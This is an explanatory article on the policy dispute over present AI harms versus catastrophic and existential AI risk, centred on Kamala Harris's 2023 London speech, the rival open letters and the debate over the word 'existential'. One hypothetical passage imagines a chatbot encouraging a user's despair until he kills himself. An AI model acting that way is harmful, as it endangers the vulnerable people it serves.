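# Present AI harms versus catastrophic AI risk: how officials rank them

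## What are present harms and catastrophic risks, and how did they become rivals?

Public policy on artificial intelligence (AI) deals with two kinds of danger. AI systems already harm people. Police arrest the wrong person after a faulty facial-recognition match, an algorithm cuts off somebody's disability benefit, or a stranger uses AI to turn a woman's holiday photograph into pornography. Many researchers and company executives also warn that more capable systems could kill millions of people, or everyone. Governments have limited staff, money and legislative time, and many officials have concluded that the harms already happening should come first. US Vice President Kamala Harris argued for addressing present harms in a speech in London in November 2023, and the European Union (EU) began its AI law by sorting systems by how people use them.

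### The terms

Present harms are injuries that AI systems already cause to identifiable people or groups, such as a man spending a night in a cell because software confused his face with someone else's. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a review of 172 pieces of computing research, sorts such harms into five types. Representational harms demean or stereotype a group. Allocative harms deny people a loan, a job or a benefit. Quality-of-service harms arise when a system works worse for some users than for others. Interpersonal harms arise when a system damages relations between people, as in stalking or abuse. The fifth type, harm to society at large, does not fully fit the definition, because misinformation can erode public trust without an identifiable victim.

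Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI contributes to mass death or damage on a national or global scale. Researchers have no agreed threshold for a global catastrophe. *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, submitted to a UK parliamentary committee by Avin, Sundaram and colleagues, reports that key works require the loss of a tenth of humanity or, on lower thresholds, more than 10 million deaths. A common example is a pandemic started deliberately with AI's help. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model might supply expert knowledge to people who lack it, other software might suggest a deadlier pathogen, and cheap gene synthesis might let a small group make it. The paper cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers repurposed a system for designing medicines and got thousands of potential chemical warfare agents.

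Existential risk is the most extreme part of catastrophic risk. The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which applied the term to any risk whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His AI example is a machine far more intelligent than any person, with a badly chosen goal. Its makers ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. The damage must be permanent, so Bostrom did not count a world war with conventional weapons, which would be horrible but from which humanity could eventually recover.

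People on both sides of the later dispute have used these words loosely. Swoboda and colleagues noticed that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who worries about existential risk, seems to treat "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms. Aidan Gomez, who thinks that worry is overdone, replaced "existential threats" with "long-term risks". Gomez's substitution matters more because it treats a term for how severe a risk is as if it also meant that the risk is far off.

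A harm's scale, certainty and timing can vary independently. The wrongful arrest is small, certain and already past, while Bostrom's runaway calculator would destroy everyone, might never exist, and has no date. A global and very uncertain danger can also be immediate, as it was on the day of the first atomic bomb test, when some people feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that was impossible, but Bostrom classed it as a true existential risk because people must act on the evidence they have. AI has mixed cases too. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, of the University of Connecticut, argued that AI systems already in use could influence decisions about climate change and nuclear war, which would make present technology a global danger. Next year's wrongful arrests have no identifiable victims yet, but officials predict them from a record of earlier arrests. No such record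 exists for an engineered pandemic.

### The quarrel of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and within a few months researchers were arguing in public about which dangers deserved alarm. The first big argument was over *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risk. The signatories, who included Bengio, Elon Musk and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures.

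The letter covered more immediate concerns as well as the far future. Its signatories asked whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", but they also asked about propaganda and lost jobs. Their demands included watermarks for synthetic media, outside audits and liability for harm that AI causes.

The first work cited in the letter's first footnote was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models. Its four listed authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, rejected the letter. On 31 March they replied with the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. They called the harms from AI "real and present", traced them to the people and corporations that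 deploy automated systems, and asked regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. They thought fantasies of utopia or apocalypse were a dangerous distraction.

The two camps disagreed less about remedies than their tone suggests. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the four agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, and had proposed them in 2021. They objected to the "fearmongering and AI hype" around those recommendations, which they thought steered discussion towards imaginary machines. Mitchell said in an interview for Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, answered that people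 should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a much shorter text, the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited computer scientists alive. Goudarzi (2023) put the total at more than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals. The organisers wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks, so they left present harms out of the sentence. But in the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they called it crucial to address the damage people around the world already feel.

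That did not satisfy the critics. Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, responded with an opinion article in Scientific American, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, and accused corporate laboratories of using talk of extinction to misdirect regulators. A coalition letter on the website of Free Press, a US media-advocacy group, was more personal. Its signatories, some of them in exile, wrote that they had lived through AI-driven discrimination and surveillance, and that official consultations sidelined them because they talked about "real and present danger and not science fiction".

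Other ethics researchers were less combative, and some people saw no need to choose between present harms and catastrophic risks. In June 2023 the leaders of FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, issued a statement on AI harms that attacked nobody. They gave the example of inaccurate or biased algorithms that deny people life-saving healthcare, and urged policymakers to use the tools that researchers already had. Gebru signed, as did at least five people who had signed the pause letter: Vincent Conitzer, Andrew Critch, Zachary Kenton, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Roman Yampolskiy. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh signed both this statement and the one on extinction. Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office who also signed, said through her working group that present harms and uncertain future hazards both warranted urgent attention,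 VentureBeat reported.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) later measured the split in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They collected 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent dangerous AI behaviour, and had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field. About 95.4% engaged with it barely or not at all. Only 32 papers were openly hostile, and hostility was more common in ethics (1.48% of papers) than in safety (0.34%). The figures for the small categories are rough, because the researchers' own scores at first agreed only modestly with the model's, and they revised some of theirs after reading its reasoning. Still, the two fields clearly ignored each other for the most part in their research, and the fighting took place in open letters and the press.

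### Three claims that people run together

People who side with present harms often make three claims at once. The priority claim is that present harms should come before catastrophic risk. The distraction hypothesis is that attention to catastrophic risk takes attention away from present harms. The personal claim, which some speakers add, is that a present harm is itself existential for the person who suffers it. Someone can hold any one of these and reject the other two.

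An official might make the priority claim by reasoning that her department should start with auditing a benefits algorithm, because it knows how to do that and has no idea how to stop a machine takeover. She could hold this view even if she thought that talk of takeovers had never taken an inspector away from the audit, and that losing a benefit is not "existential".

The distraction hypothesis is just as separable. Someone who greatly fears extinction could accept that headlines about the end of humanity push wrongful arrests off the front page, and still think the trade-off worthwhile. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sets out the usual case for the hypothesis, which is that talent, funding and attention are finite, so whatever goes to unlikely disasters is lost to the people AI is hurting now, who often belong to marginalised groups.

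Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument in steps. Its defenders hold that talk of existential risk draws hype and investment to AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debate, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not exist yet. They infer that these effects distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues judged the argument largely unsupported, because other causes explain the effects better (ChatGPT itself, for example, better explains the investment) and because attention to one kind of risk need not reduce attention to the other. They did concede some trade-offs. Removing bias from training data, for example, might do nothing about existential risk. One of the team, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious stake in the answer. Much of their evidence consists of laws and orders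 on present harms that politicians adopted anyway. This is evidence that present harms still got attention, but not of how much more they would have got without the talk of existential risk.

Bostrom's classification of risks gives the personal claim some unexpected support. He sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal), and gave a lifetime prison sentence as an example of a terminal outcome for one person. By that measure, a man imprisoned for life because of a false match has suffered a terminal harm. Bostrom called risks "existential" only if they were both terminal and global. So a person could accept that the prisoner has lost everything, still rank a threat to all of humanity higher, and see no sign that either concern crowds out the other.

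### Rules for uses and rules for models

Lawmakers can base a company's duties on what people use its AI system for, such as hiring or policing, or on the model's capability or training scale, regardless of how it is used. Much of the later policy dispute is about this difference between use-based and model-based regulation. Suppose one firm sells a small program that screens job applications, and another has a huge, unreleased model that can perform many different tasks. A use-based law would cover the screening program immediately, but the large model only once someone put it to a listed use. Under a model-based law, only the large model would be covered, perhaps before its training was finished.

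Use-based rules suit present harms, which mostly come from particular applications, and model-based rules suit catastrophic risk, where the fear is what a powerful model could do whoever uses it, or with nobody controlling it. The match is imperfect, since designing a weapon is also a use and a deepfake can come from a very large model. The pause letter was a model-based proposal. In *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute explained that it wanted to stop the training of models larger than GPT-4, not the use of systems already on the market, which were the ones its critics were complaining about. Any such rule also needs a workable threshold, and Mitchell told Reuters that she could not tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill aimed at the largest models, he objected that smaller,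 specialised ones might prove just as disruptive.

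## What did Vice President Harris say in London in 2023?

In a speech at the US Embassy in London on 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris spent more time on present AI harms than on catastrophic risk. She discussed catastrophic risk first but did not say which mattered more. President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI two days earlier, and the speech fell on the first day of the AI Safety Summit, which the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had convened at Bletchley Park. Harris was due to attend the summit the next day.

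### The speech in order

The White House transcript covers 16 minutes. Harris mentioned Sunak's summit in one sentence near the start, then said she would "speak more broadly" about the principles behind American policy. She argued that leaders had a duty to protect the public from AI's potential harms and to ensure everyone could enjoy its benefits, such as new medicines and better harvests.

Harris began with the largest harms. She said AI might enable cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale, or help somebody formulate biological weapons "that could endanger the lives of millions". People often call these the existential threats of AI, she said, because "they could endanger the very existence of humanity". She said the threats were "without question" profound and required global action.

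Both of her examples involve people using AI as a weapon. She did not mention machines escaping human control, the danger in Bostrom's story of the runaway calculator. Sunak had raised that danger less than a week earlier, warning of an extreme and unlikely case in which "humanity could lose control of AI completely", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023). The label "existential", which Harris repeated, was also loose, because an attack that killed millions would be a catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one in Bostrom's sense.

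Harris then said that there were "additional threats that also demand our action", which were already causing harm and which, to many people, "also feel existential". She gave four examples, each as a question:

- A faulty AI algorithm gets an elderly man thrown off his healthcare plan. Is that not existential for him?
- An abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfake photographs. Is that not existential for her?
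- A young father goes to prison wrongly because of biased facial recognition. Is that not existential for his family?
- People around the world cannot tell fact from fiction because of a flood of AI-enabled disinformation. Is that not existential for democracy?

The disinformation example is unlike the others, because the damage to a democracy builds up slowly and has many causes.

Harris used these examples to propose that the definition of AI safety must cover "the full spectrum of AI risk". She included "threats to humanity as a whole" and threats to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable populations. She said that governments must manage all of them before AI could be "truly safe".

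Harris widened the idea of AI safety to include present harms, but she did not dismiss catastrophic risk. She linked the two with the words "additional", "also" and "as well as". People who emphasize present harms tend to combine three claims: that these harms are existential for the people they affect, that they should come first, and that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from them. Harris made only the first claim, and mildly, saying that these harms "feel" existential to many people.

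Most of the remaining speech was about policy. Harris recalled that before generative AI became famous, the administration had brought together computer scientists, civil rights activists, business leaders and legal scholars to deal with "predictable threats", including deepfakes, privacy violations and algorithmic discrimination. She called AI companies' voluntary safety promises an initial step, arguing that without regulation some companies would choose profit over their customers' wellbeing. She asked Congress for legislation and reminded companies that existing consumer-protection law applied to them. She also rejected a "false choice" between protecting the public and advancing innovation, not between present harms and catastrophic risk.

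### The case for a change of emphasis

There is good evidence that Harris meant to shift attention to present harms without dismissing catastrophic risks. The word count is the weakest evidence. She used 56 words on cyberattacks and bioweapons and 119 on the harms already happening, up to and including the question about democracy, but a story about a person takes more words than the name of a weapon, so the ratio proves little. Stronger evidence is that she later returned to discrimination, deepfakes and privacy but never to cyberattacks or bioweapons.

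Her office was more explicit in a background note from an unnamed White House official, which it sent to journalists about half an hour before she spoke. Bilbassy-Charters (2023) reproduced the note for the rest of the press in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*. The official wrote that many people in the debate wanted governments and companies to have an "overriding focus" on catastrophic threats, and that Harris would argue in Britain that they must also address harms "happening here and now". The official explained that she had often asked "existential to whom?" because the catastrophic risks "that dominate the headlines" are existential to humanity, while present harms can feel existential to individuals.

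That is an argument about balance, and the same note added that Harris believed "we can and must address both categories of harm". If anything, the excerpts her office released with it emphasized catastrophic risk, since they included the whole passage on cyberattacks and bioweapons but replaced the four examples with an ellipsis. Still, journalists could see what was new in the speech. *Kamala Harris to urge AI summit to look beyond doomsday risks* (Stickings, 2023) had previewed it the day before, based on much the same briefing.

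After Harris spoke, her office emphasized the present harms. Its summary of the day, archived by The American Presidency Project as *ICYMI*, mentioned "current and looming risks" in general, then said she had "specifically called out" ways AI was already hurting people. It did not mention cyberattacks or bioweapons. The press coverage the office recommended included a New York Times article headlined "Existential Harm From A.I.? It's Already Here, Says Harris".

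The clearest sign came on 2 November, when Harris went to Bletchley. Green (2023), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023*, relayed another official's account of what she would tell the leaders there, which described the full spectrum of risks as "threats to individuals, communities, institutions, and democracy". It left out humanity as a whole, which had come first in the list a day earlier. The session was closed to the press, so this is evidence of what her staff planned, not of what she said. The omission may have been only careless abbreviation, but one would expect that kind of carelessness from people focused on present harms.

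Harris spoke to journalists on Thursday afternoon. In *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters* (2023), she said that people should define existential threats "not only by what they may be but who they may harm", so that the definition might differ depending on who was involved. This goes further than her Wednesday speech, in which she said that some harms felt existential to their victims. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini had already used "existential" in a similar way.

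The place and the date also support this reading. Sunak had focused on the most advanced systems and the worst they might do. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, told ITPro Today that the prime minister chose this focus to avoid duplicating work in other forums, such as the G7 group of rich democracies. By White's account, the British were dividing up the work and had not judged present harms unimportant. The Americans still pushed for a broader event. An anonymous source familiar with the matter told ITPro Today that Harris's office had helped get civil society leaders invited to Bletchley, amid concern that the guest list favoured industry.

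Reuters' *US Vice President Harris calls for action* (2023) cited two sources who said Harris had also invited several research groups to a closed-door meeting at the embassy on the summit's first day, which meant some guests might have to leave Bletchley early. Sachin Dev Duggal, the founder of a London AI company, complained that the meeting "undermines the core focus here". A source in Britain's technology department was more relaxed but said, "We would obviously prefer it if guests didn't leave early."

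### What she announced

Harris brought a package of new policies to London, which is better evidence of the administration's priorities than the number of words she gave each danger. A White House fact sheet lists four main initiatives and three smaller ones.

Only the US AI Safety Institute had an obvious connection with catastrophic risk. The administration was setting it up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute would develop ways to evaluate and reduce "dangerous capabilities" in AI models, a term that in this field usually covers things like helping somebody build a weapon. It would also do red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. To address present harms, it would write guidance for regulators on watermarking AI-generated content, protecting privacy and reducing algorithmic discrimination. Harris described its purpose simply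 as testing whether AI models were safe for public use.

The draft rules for the government's own use of AI dealt almost entirely with present harms. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies operate, published them for comment. They applied to uses of AI that affect people's rights and safety in areas such as health, education, employment, benefits, policing and immigration. An agency that wanted to use AI to decide who gets a disability benefit, for example, would have to assess the likely effects first, consult the public, train its staff, watch for problems once the system was running, and offer people a way to appeal.

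Ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, promised a combined total of more than $200 million, and this money too was mostly for present harms. They planned to focus their giving on five areas: democracy and rights, innovation in the public interest, workers, transparency, and international rules. Work on transparency and international rules could also serve research on catastrophic risk, but the foundations did not name that research in any of the five areas. The money was private, so Harris could only encourage the foundations to give it.

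The United States had issued the Political Declaration on the Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February. Countries that endorse it accept norms for military AI, including compliance with the laws of war, proper training, rigorous testing and legal review. The declaration does not fit solely under present harms or catastrophic risk, because a faulty targeting system might kill one family or help to start a war, and better testing could reduce both dangers. Harris said that 30 countries had joined, though the fact sheet lists 31 in addition to the United States.

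All three smaller initiatives dealt with present harms:

- The White House would host a virtual hackathon to build tools that detect and block fraudulent phone calls, especially calls in which criminals use AI-generated voices to steal from elderly people.
- It called on all nations to support international standards for labelling AI-generated content and for proving that a government message is authentic.
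- The State Department would work with the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of 38 countries, on a pledge to respect human rights when governments develop, buy or use AI.

Six of the seven initiatives were about present harms or military conduct, and the seventh, the institute, covered both present harms and catastrophic risk. Harris was adding to Biden's executive order, which also dealt with both, so the initiatives alone understate the administration's interest in catastrophic risk. She said the order would require developers to give the government the results of their safety tests. ITPro Today reported that it also directed agencies funding life-science projects to take steps against the use of AI to engineer dangerous biological materials. Since some of the work on catastrophic risk was already under way, it made sense for her to focus on other measures in London.

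### How people read the speech

Politico's Eugene Daniels and Vincent Manancourt called the speech "a gentle rebuke to Sunak's summit", in a report preserved in *FLASHBACK* (2024) by The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that had led a coalition letter thanking Harris for the speech. Harris criticised nobody by name, and her only direct reference to the summit was polite. But she promised to "speak more broadly" immediately after that reference, and her aides told Politico that they wanted every country, including Britain, to treat the American approach as a blueprint. "Gentle rebuke" seems about right for the occasion as a whole, though someone who read only the transcript might miss the criticism.

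British officials showed no offence at Harris's speech. Sunak told her at Downing Street that evening that it had been "incredibly significant", according to Bilbassy-Charters. The Independent's *Vice president Harris sets out measures* quoted a Downing Street source who was pleased to have such a strong cast. Matt Clifford, Sunak's lead official on the summit, gave a more substantial reply. He told reporters that the distinction between short-term and long-term risks was "overblown", because companies were already training models that were in some cases 50 times more powerful than current ones. If he was right, some of the dangers that Sunak wanted to discuss were also near-term risks. But Harris had distinguished threats that were "currently causing harm" from threats that were not, rather than sorting them by how soon they might arrive, so a danger due next year would still belong to the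 second group.

In *Kamala Harris doesn't get AI*, published in the British conservative magazine The Spectator, Colwell called the speech 14 minutes of "waffle". He objected that people were already bad at all the things Harris had mentioned. He said that insurers accidentally dropped old people from their plans, police locked up innocent men, and disinformation was a permanent evil. He argued that AI was supposed to make up for human error, but Harris seemed to think it would create errors out of nothing. He added that not everything was about civil rights, and that sometimes the issue really was that a badly programmed technology might kill everyone.

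The complaint about human error has some merit. Harris did not compare the algorithms with the clerks and detectives they replace, and an algorithm that wrongly removed fewer people than the clerks did would be an improvement, though still terrible for the people it removed. But she did not say that AI had invented these harms, only that it was causing them, and she blamed "faulty" and "biased" systems. The charge of "waffle" is harder to defend, because the speech came with a new federal institute and draft rules for every federal agency. Colwell granted that Harris had acknowledged early on that AI could kill us all, though "not explicitly". She was more explicit than that, since she spoke of danger to "the very existence of humanity".

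Transformer's *What Kamala Harris means for AI regulation* focused on her acknowledgement of existential risk. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, ran the piece in July 2024, when Harris looked likely to become the Democratic candidate for president. It concluded that she took existential risk seriously, and noted her interest in broadening "AI safety" to include present harms. It was right about the acknowledgement, but overstated her position by saying she had "called for legislation to tackle those risks", meaning the existential ones. Harris asked for legislation to strengthen AI safety, which she had defined to include everything from bioweapons to health insurance. Her reasons for regulation were the wellbeing of customers, the safety of communities and the stability of democracies. Either a law to prevent extinction or a law against biased hiring software would have met her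 request.

People who cared most about present harms welcomed the definition. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs and Senator Edward Markey had written to Harris the day before to urge her to keep promoting civil rights. In *Following Speech on AI at US Embassy in London* (2023), from Jacobs's office, they praised her "inclusive" idea of AI safety and asked Congress for comprehensive laws on privacy, fairness and transparency. They did not mention bioweapons. A year later, Scientific American's *How the Next President Will Determine the Future of AI* (2024) said Harris had broadened the meaning of "existential" beyond human extinction.

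Readers with these opposed priorities could all find support in the same few paragraphs because Harris's definition included every risk. She said that leaders "must manage all these dangers", but she did not say which to address first when money or staff run short. The text of the speech alone therefore does not prove that she ranked present harms first.

### What became of the four examples

Harris named no victims, so the speech doesn't show which real cases, if any, she had in mind. But there are documented cases of each kind from before and after it.

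The clearest federal response has been to deepfake abuse. Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, it amended federal communications law to add criminal prohibitions on publishing intimate images, whether real or forged with AI, without the subject's consent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), which enforces the law's rules for online platforms, says that since 19 May 2026 platforms have had to offer victims a way to request removal, and to take down an image and known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC has also sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools.

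The National Network to End Domestic Violence, a US charity, wrote in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Becomes Law* that delays in removal make everything worse for survivors, from emotional distress to threats to their jobs, housing and safety. Before the Act, many survivors had to take their removal requests from platform to platform, often without success.

The first person convicted under the Act did something very like what Harris described. James Strahler, a 37-year-old from Columbus, Ohio, harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio reported in *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* that he had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone. He made a pornographic video that appeared to show one woman with her own father and sent it to her co-workers. He demanded nude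 photographs from the women's mothers and threatened to circulate obscene images of their daughters if they refused. He also left voicemails threatening rape and mentioned his victims' home addresses. He pleaded guilty in April 2026, and the Ohio broadcaster WHIO reported that a judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison. The sentence also covered cyberstalking and obscene images of children, so it does not show what the sentence for a deepfake offence alone would be.

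For the other three examples, the federal rules are older or narrower. Two weeks after Harris spoke, the families of two dead patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it had relied on a faulty algorithm to stop paying for nursing care that the patients' doctors thought necessary. UnitedHealth denied that the software made coverage decisions. The case only partly matches Harris's example, because the patients had lost payment for care, not membership of a plan. Medicare, the federal health programme for older Americans, requires participating private insurers to judge medical necessity on each patient's circumstances, and its administrators said in 2024 that an algorithm could not replace that judgement.

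False facial-recognition matches had already led to wrongful arrests before Harris's speech. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches and held him for about 30 hours because software had matched his driving-licence photograph to a blurry picture of the thief. Harris spoke of imprisonment, though Williams was never convicted. He sued the city under civil-rights law, which lets people claim compensation for an arrest without good cause, whether or not a computer was involved.

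Harris told journalists at Bletchley that disinformation was "one of the greatest threats to democracy", but her evidence was Russia's interference in the 2016 election, long before ChatGPT. Within three months, in January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which an AI-generated imitation of Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission ruled the next month that AI-generated voices fall under an existing law restricting automated calls. The ruling does not cover false videos on social media. The primary went ahead, so the episode is evidence of AI-enabled deception, but not of an existential threat to democracy.

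| Harris's example | A documented case | Federal rules |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm removes a man from his health plan | Families sued UnitedHealth in 2023 over nursing care that they say an algorithm cut short; the company disputes this | Private Medicare plans must consider each patient's circumstances |
| An abusive partner uses explicit deepfakes | James Strahler, convicted in 2026 of crimes including publishing AI forgeries | TAKE IT DOWN Act: criminal penalties, and removal within 48 hours of a valid request |
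| Facial recognition sends a father to prison | Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a false match | General civil-rights law allows victims to sue |
| Disinformation hides the truth from voters | A fake Biden voice phoned New Hampshire voters in 2024 | Limits on automated calls cover AI voices, but not posts on social media |

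## Can a harm to one person be an existential threat?

Harris suggested that losing a healthcare plan was "existential" for the man who lost it. Researchers who study existential risk use the word only for threats to humanity as a whole, so she was either misusing it or using it in another sense. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini had defended a similar sense in a book published the day before the speech.

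### Buolamwini and the "excoded"

Buolamwini is known for showing that commercial face-analysis software worked worst on darker-skinned women. In *Unmasking AI*, Buolamwini (2023) used the word "excoded" for people whom AI systems harm or put at risk. Her examples include a patient whom a hospital's software leaves without care, and people who lose a loan, a job interview or a flat because an algorithm screened them out. When she thinks of "x-risk" (existential risk), she wrote, "I also think of the risk and reality of being excoded".

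Buolamwini had learned the usual meaning of "existential threat" through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where donations do the most good. By her account in *Unmasking AI*, its followers went from supplying bed nets to protecting the trillions of people who might live in the future, which led them to worry about superintelligent machines. She thought they were neglecting people whom AI was already hurting. A self-driving car that fails to track a pedestrian can kill without being superintelligent, and losing medical care or housing can also kill, more slowly. She concluded that "AI systems can kill us slowly", borrowing Johan Galtung's term "structural violence", which describes institutions that harm people by keeping them from meeting basic needs.

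The word "also" allows for the usual meaning, and Buolamwini wrote that she did not oppose preventing the creation of fatal AI systems. But she called existing systems more dangerous than hypothetical ones "because they are real", which is a much weaker argument. Few people would call a real kitchen fire a greater danger than a hypothetical nuclear war next year. In an interview with IEEE Spectrum (2024), she left out the "also" and said that the x-risk she was concerned about was "the x-risk of being excoded".

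Harris did not mention Buolamwini in London, and there is no good evidence that she took the idea from her. The idea may have reached the White House through Buolamwini, though. TIME's *Joy Buolamwini* reports that she joined President Biden at a closed-door roundtable in June 2023, and she was already talking about the "ex-coded" in that interview, before her book appeared. But Harris had other sources for the same idea. According to the White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023), she met ten leaders of consumer, labour and civil-rights groups that July, and Buolamwini was not among them. They described women whom a biased algorithm had denied job interviews, and warehouse workers who skipped breaks because automated trackers monitored them. Harris's office also said that she had often asked "existential to whom?", a habit that cannot have come from Buolamwini's book,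 which was published only the day before the London speech.

### What the argument proves

Neither woman set out the argument step by step, but it amounts to this:

1. A threat is existential if it endangers someone's life or way of life.
2. AI systems already endanger some people's lives or ways of life.
3. Therefore existential threats from AI already exist.

It is hard to deny that AI systems already endanger some people. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her because of a false facial-recognition match. In *‘Unmasking AI’ and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice*, Buolamwini told Nabiha Syed that Woodruff had contractions in the holding cell.

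The argument therefore depends on the definition in the first line. That definition is reasonable in ordinary English, where people say a small firm faces an existential threat when its biggest customer leaves. But it is narrower than Buolamwini's term. She told Syed that the actor Tom Hanks had been excoded when someone used an AI-generated copy of him to advertise a service he had not endorsed. This wronged Hanks but hardly endangered his way of life. If x-risk means the risk of being excoded, a fake advertisement is an existential threat, and the term no longer separates grave harms from irritating ones.

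With the narrower definition, the argument shows that some present harms are grave, because a person who loses his liberty, home or medical care can lose the life he had. But the argument doesn't show that these harms are as large as extinction. House fires and drunk drivers are also existential threats in this personal sense, since they endanger people's lives, and nobody concludes that a house fire is as bad as the end of humanity.

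The *Statement on AI Risk* ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Calling a wrongful arrest an existential threat to the person arrested does not show that it deserves the same rank, because "existential" then refers to one person rather than all of humanity. Wrongful arrests may deserve a very high priority, but that needs a separate argument.

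Two dangers can share a label and still need different remedies. If police had to find independent evidence before arresting somebody on a facial-recognition match, fewer people would be wrongly arrested as Woodruff was, but the rule would not stop a terrorist from designing a virus. Checks on who orders synthetic DNA might stop the terrorist, but they would not prevent wrongful arrests.

People argue over the word "existential" partly because it is used to rank harms. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, recalls Geoffrey Hinton saying that Timnit Gebru's worries, unlike his own, were not "existentially serious". In Bostrom's sense of the word, he was right about most of them. But to a lawyer whose client is in jail, he must have seemed to be calling those worries unserious.

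The strict definition isn't neutral either. Bostrom counted the permanent loss of humanity's "potential" as well as extinction. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that this builds one group's values into the subject. In Bostrom's later work, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. By that standard, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree, and they want researchers to study extinction and global catastrophe separately from which futures are good. Their objection doesn't support calling one man's insurance existential, but it does show that others had stretched the word beyond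 survival before Buolamwini did.

Researchers already have a word, "crushing," for the most severe harms to individuals. On a scale that *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) takes from Bostrom, a harm is crushing if it kills someone or permanently and drastically reduces their quality of life. If Harris had used that word for the loss of a healthcare plan, she would have avoided the argument over the definition, but fewer people would probably have quoted her.

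### Four hard cases

A wrongful imprisonment is existential in the personal sense if it lasts long enough. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters and held him for about 30 hours. That was a frightening injustice, but his way of life survived it. Ten years in prison would have been an existential threat in this sense, to his family as well as to him. The definition doesn't specify how long an imprisonment must last to qualify. Neither case is existential in Bostrom's sense.

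Suppose a man kills himself after months of conversations with a chatbot that encouraged his despair. The personal sense fits him better than it fits Williams, because he has lost his life. But if he was already ill or isolated, investigators may never know whether he would have died without the chatbot. Even a large number of such deaths would not be an existential risk in the strict sense, because they would not threaten humanity's survival. If a billion people used the chatbot and it drove one in every 100,000 of them to suicide, 10,000 people would die, which would be a public-health disaster and a good reason to withdraw the product.

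The third case is an engineered pandemic that kills a million people and then ends. It is existential, in the personal sense, for each person who dies. Most people would call it a catastrophe, although *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives a higher figure, "several million fatalities", as its example of a catastrophe. But humanity recovers, so the pandemic is not existential by the strict definition.

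*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) puts the relation between catastrophic and existential risk into a formula. If C is a catastrophe and E is a permanent loss of humanity's future, then

$$P(E) = P(C) \times P(E \mid C) + P(E \text{ without } C)$$

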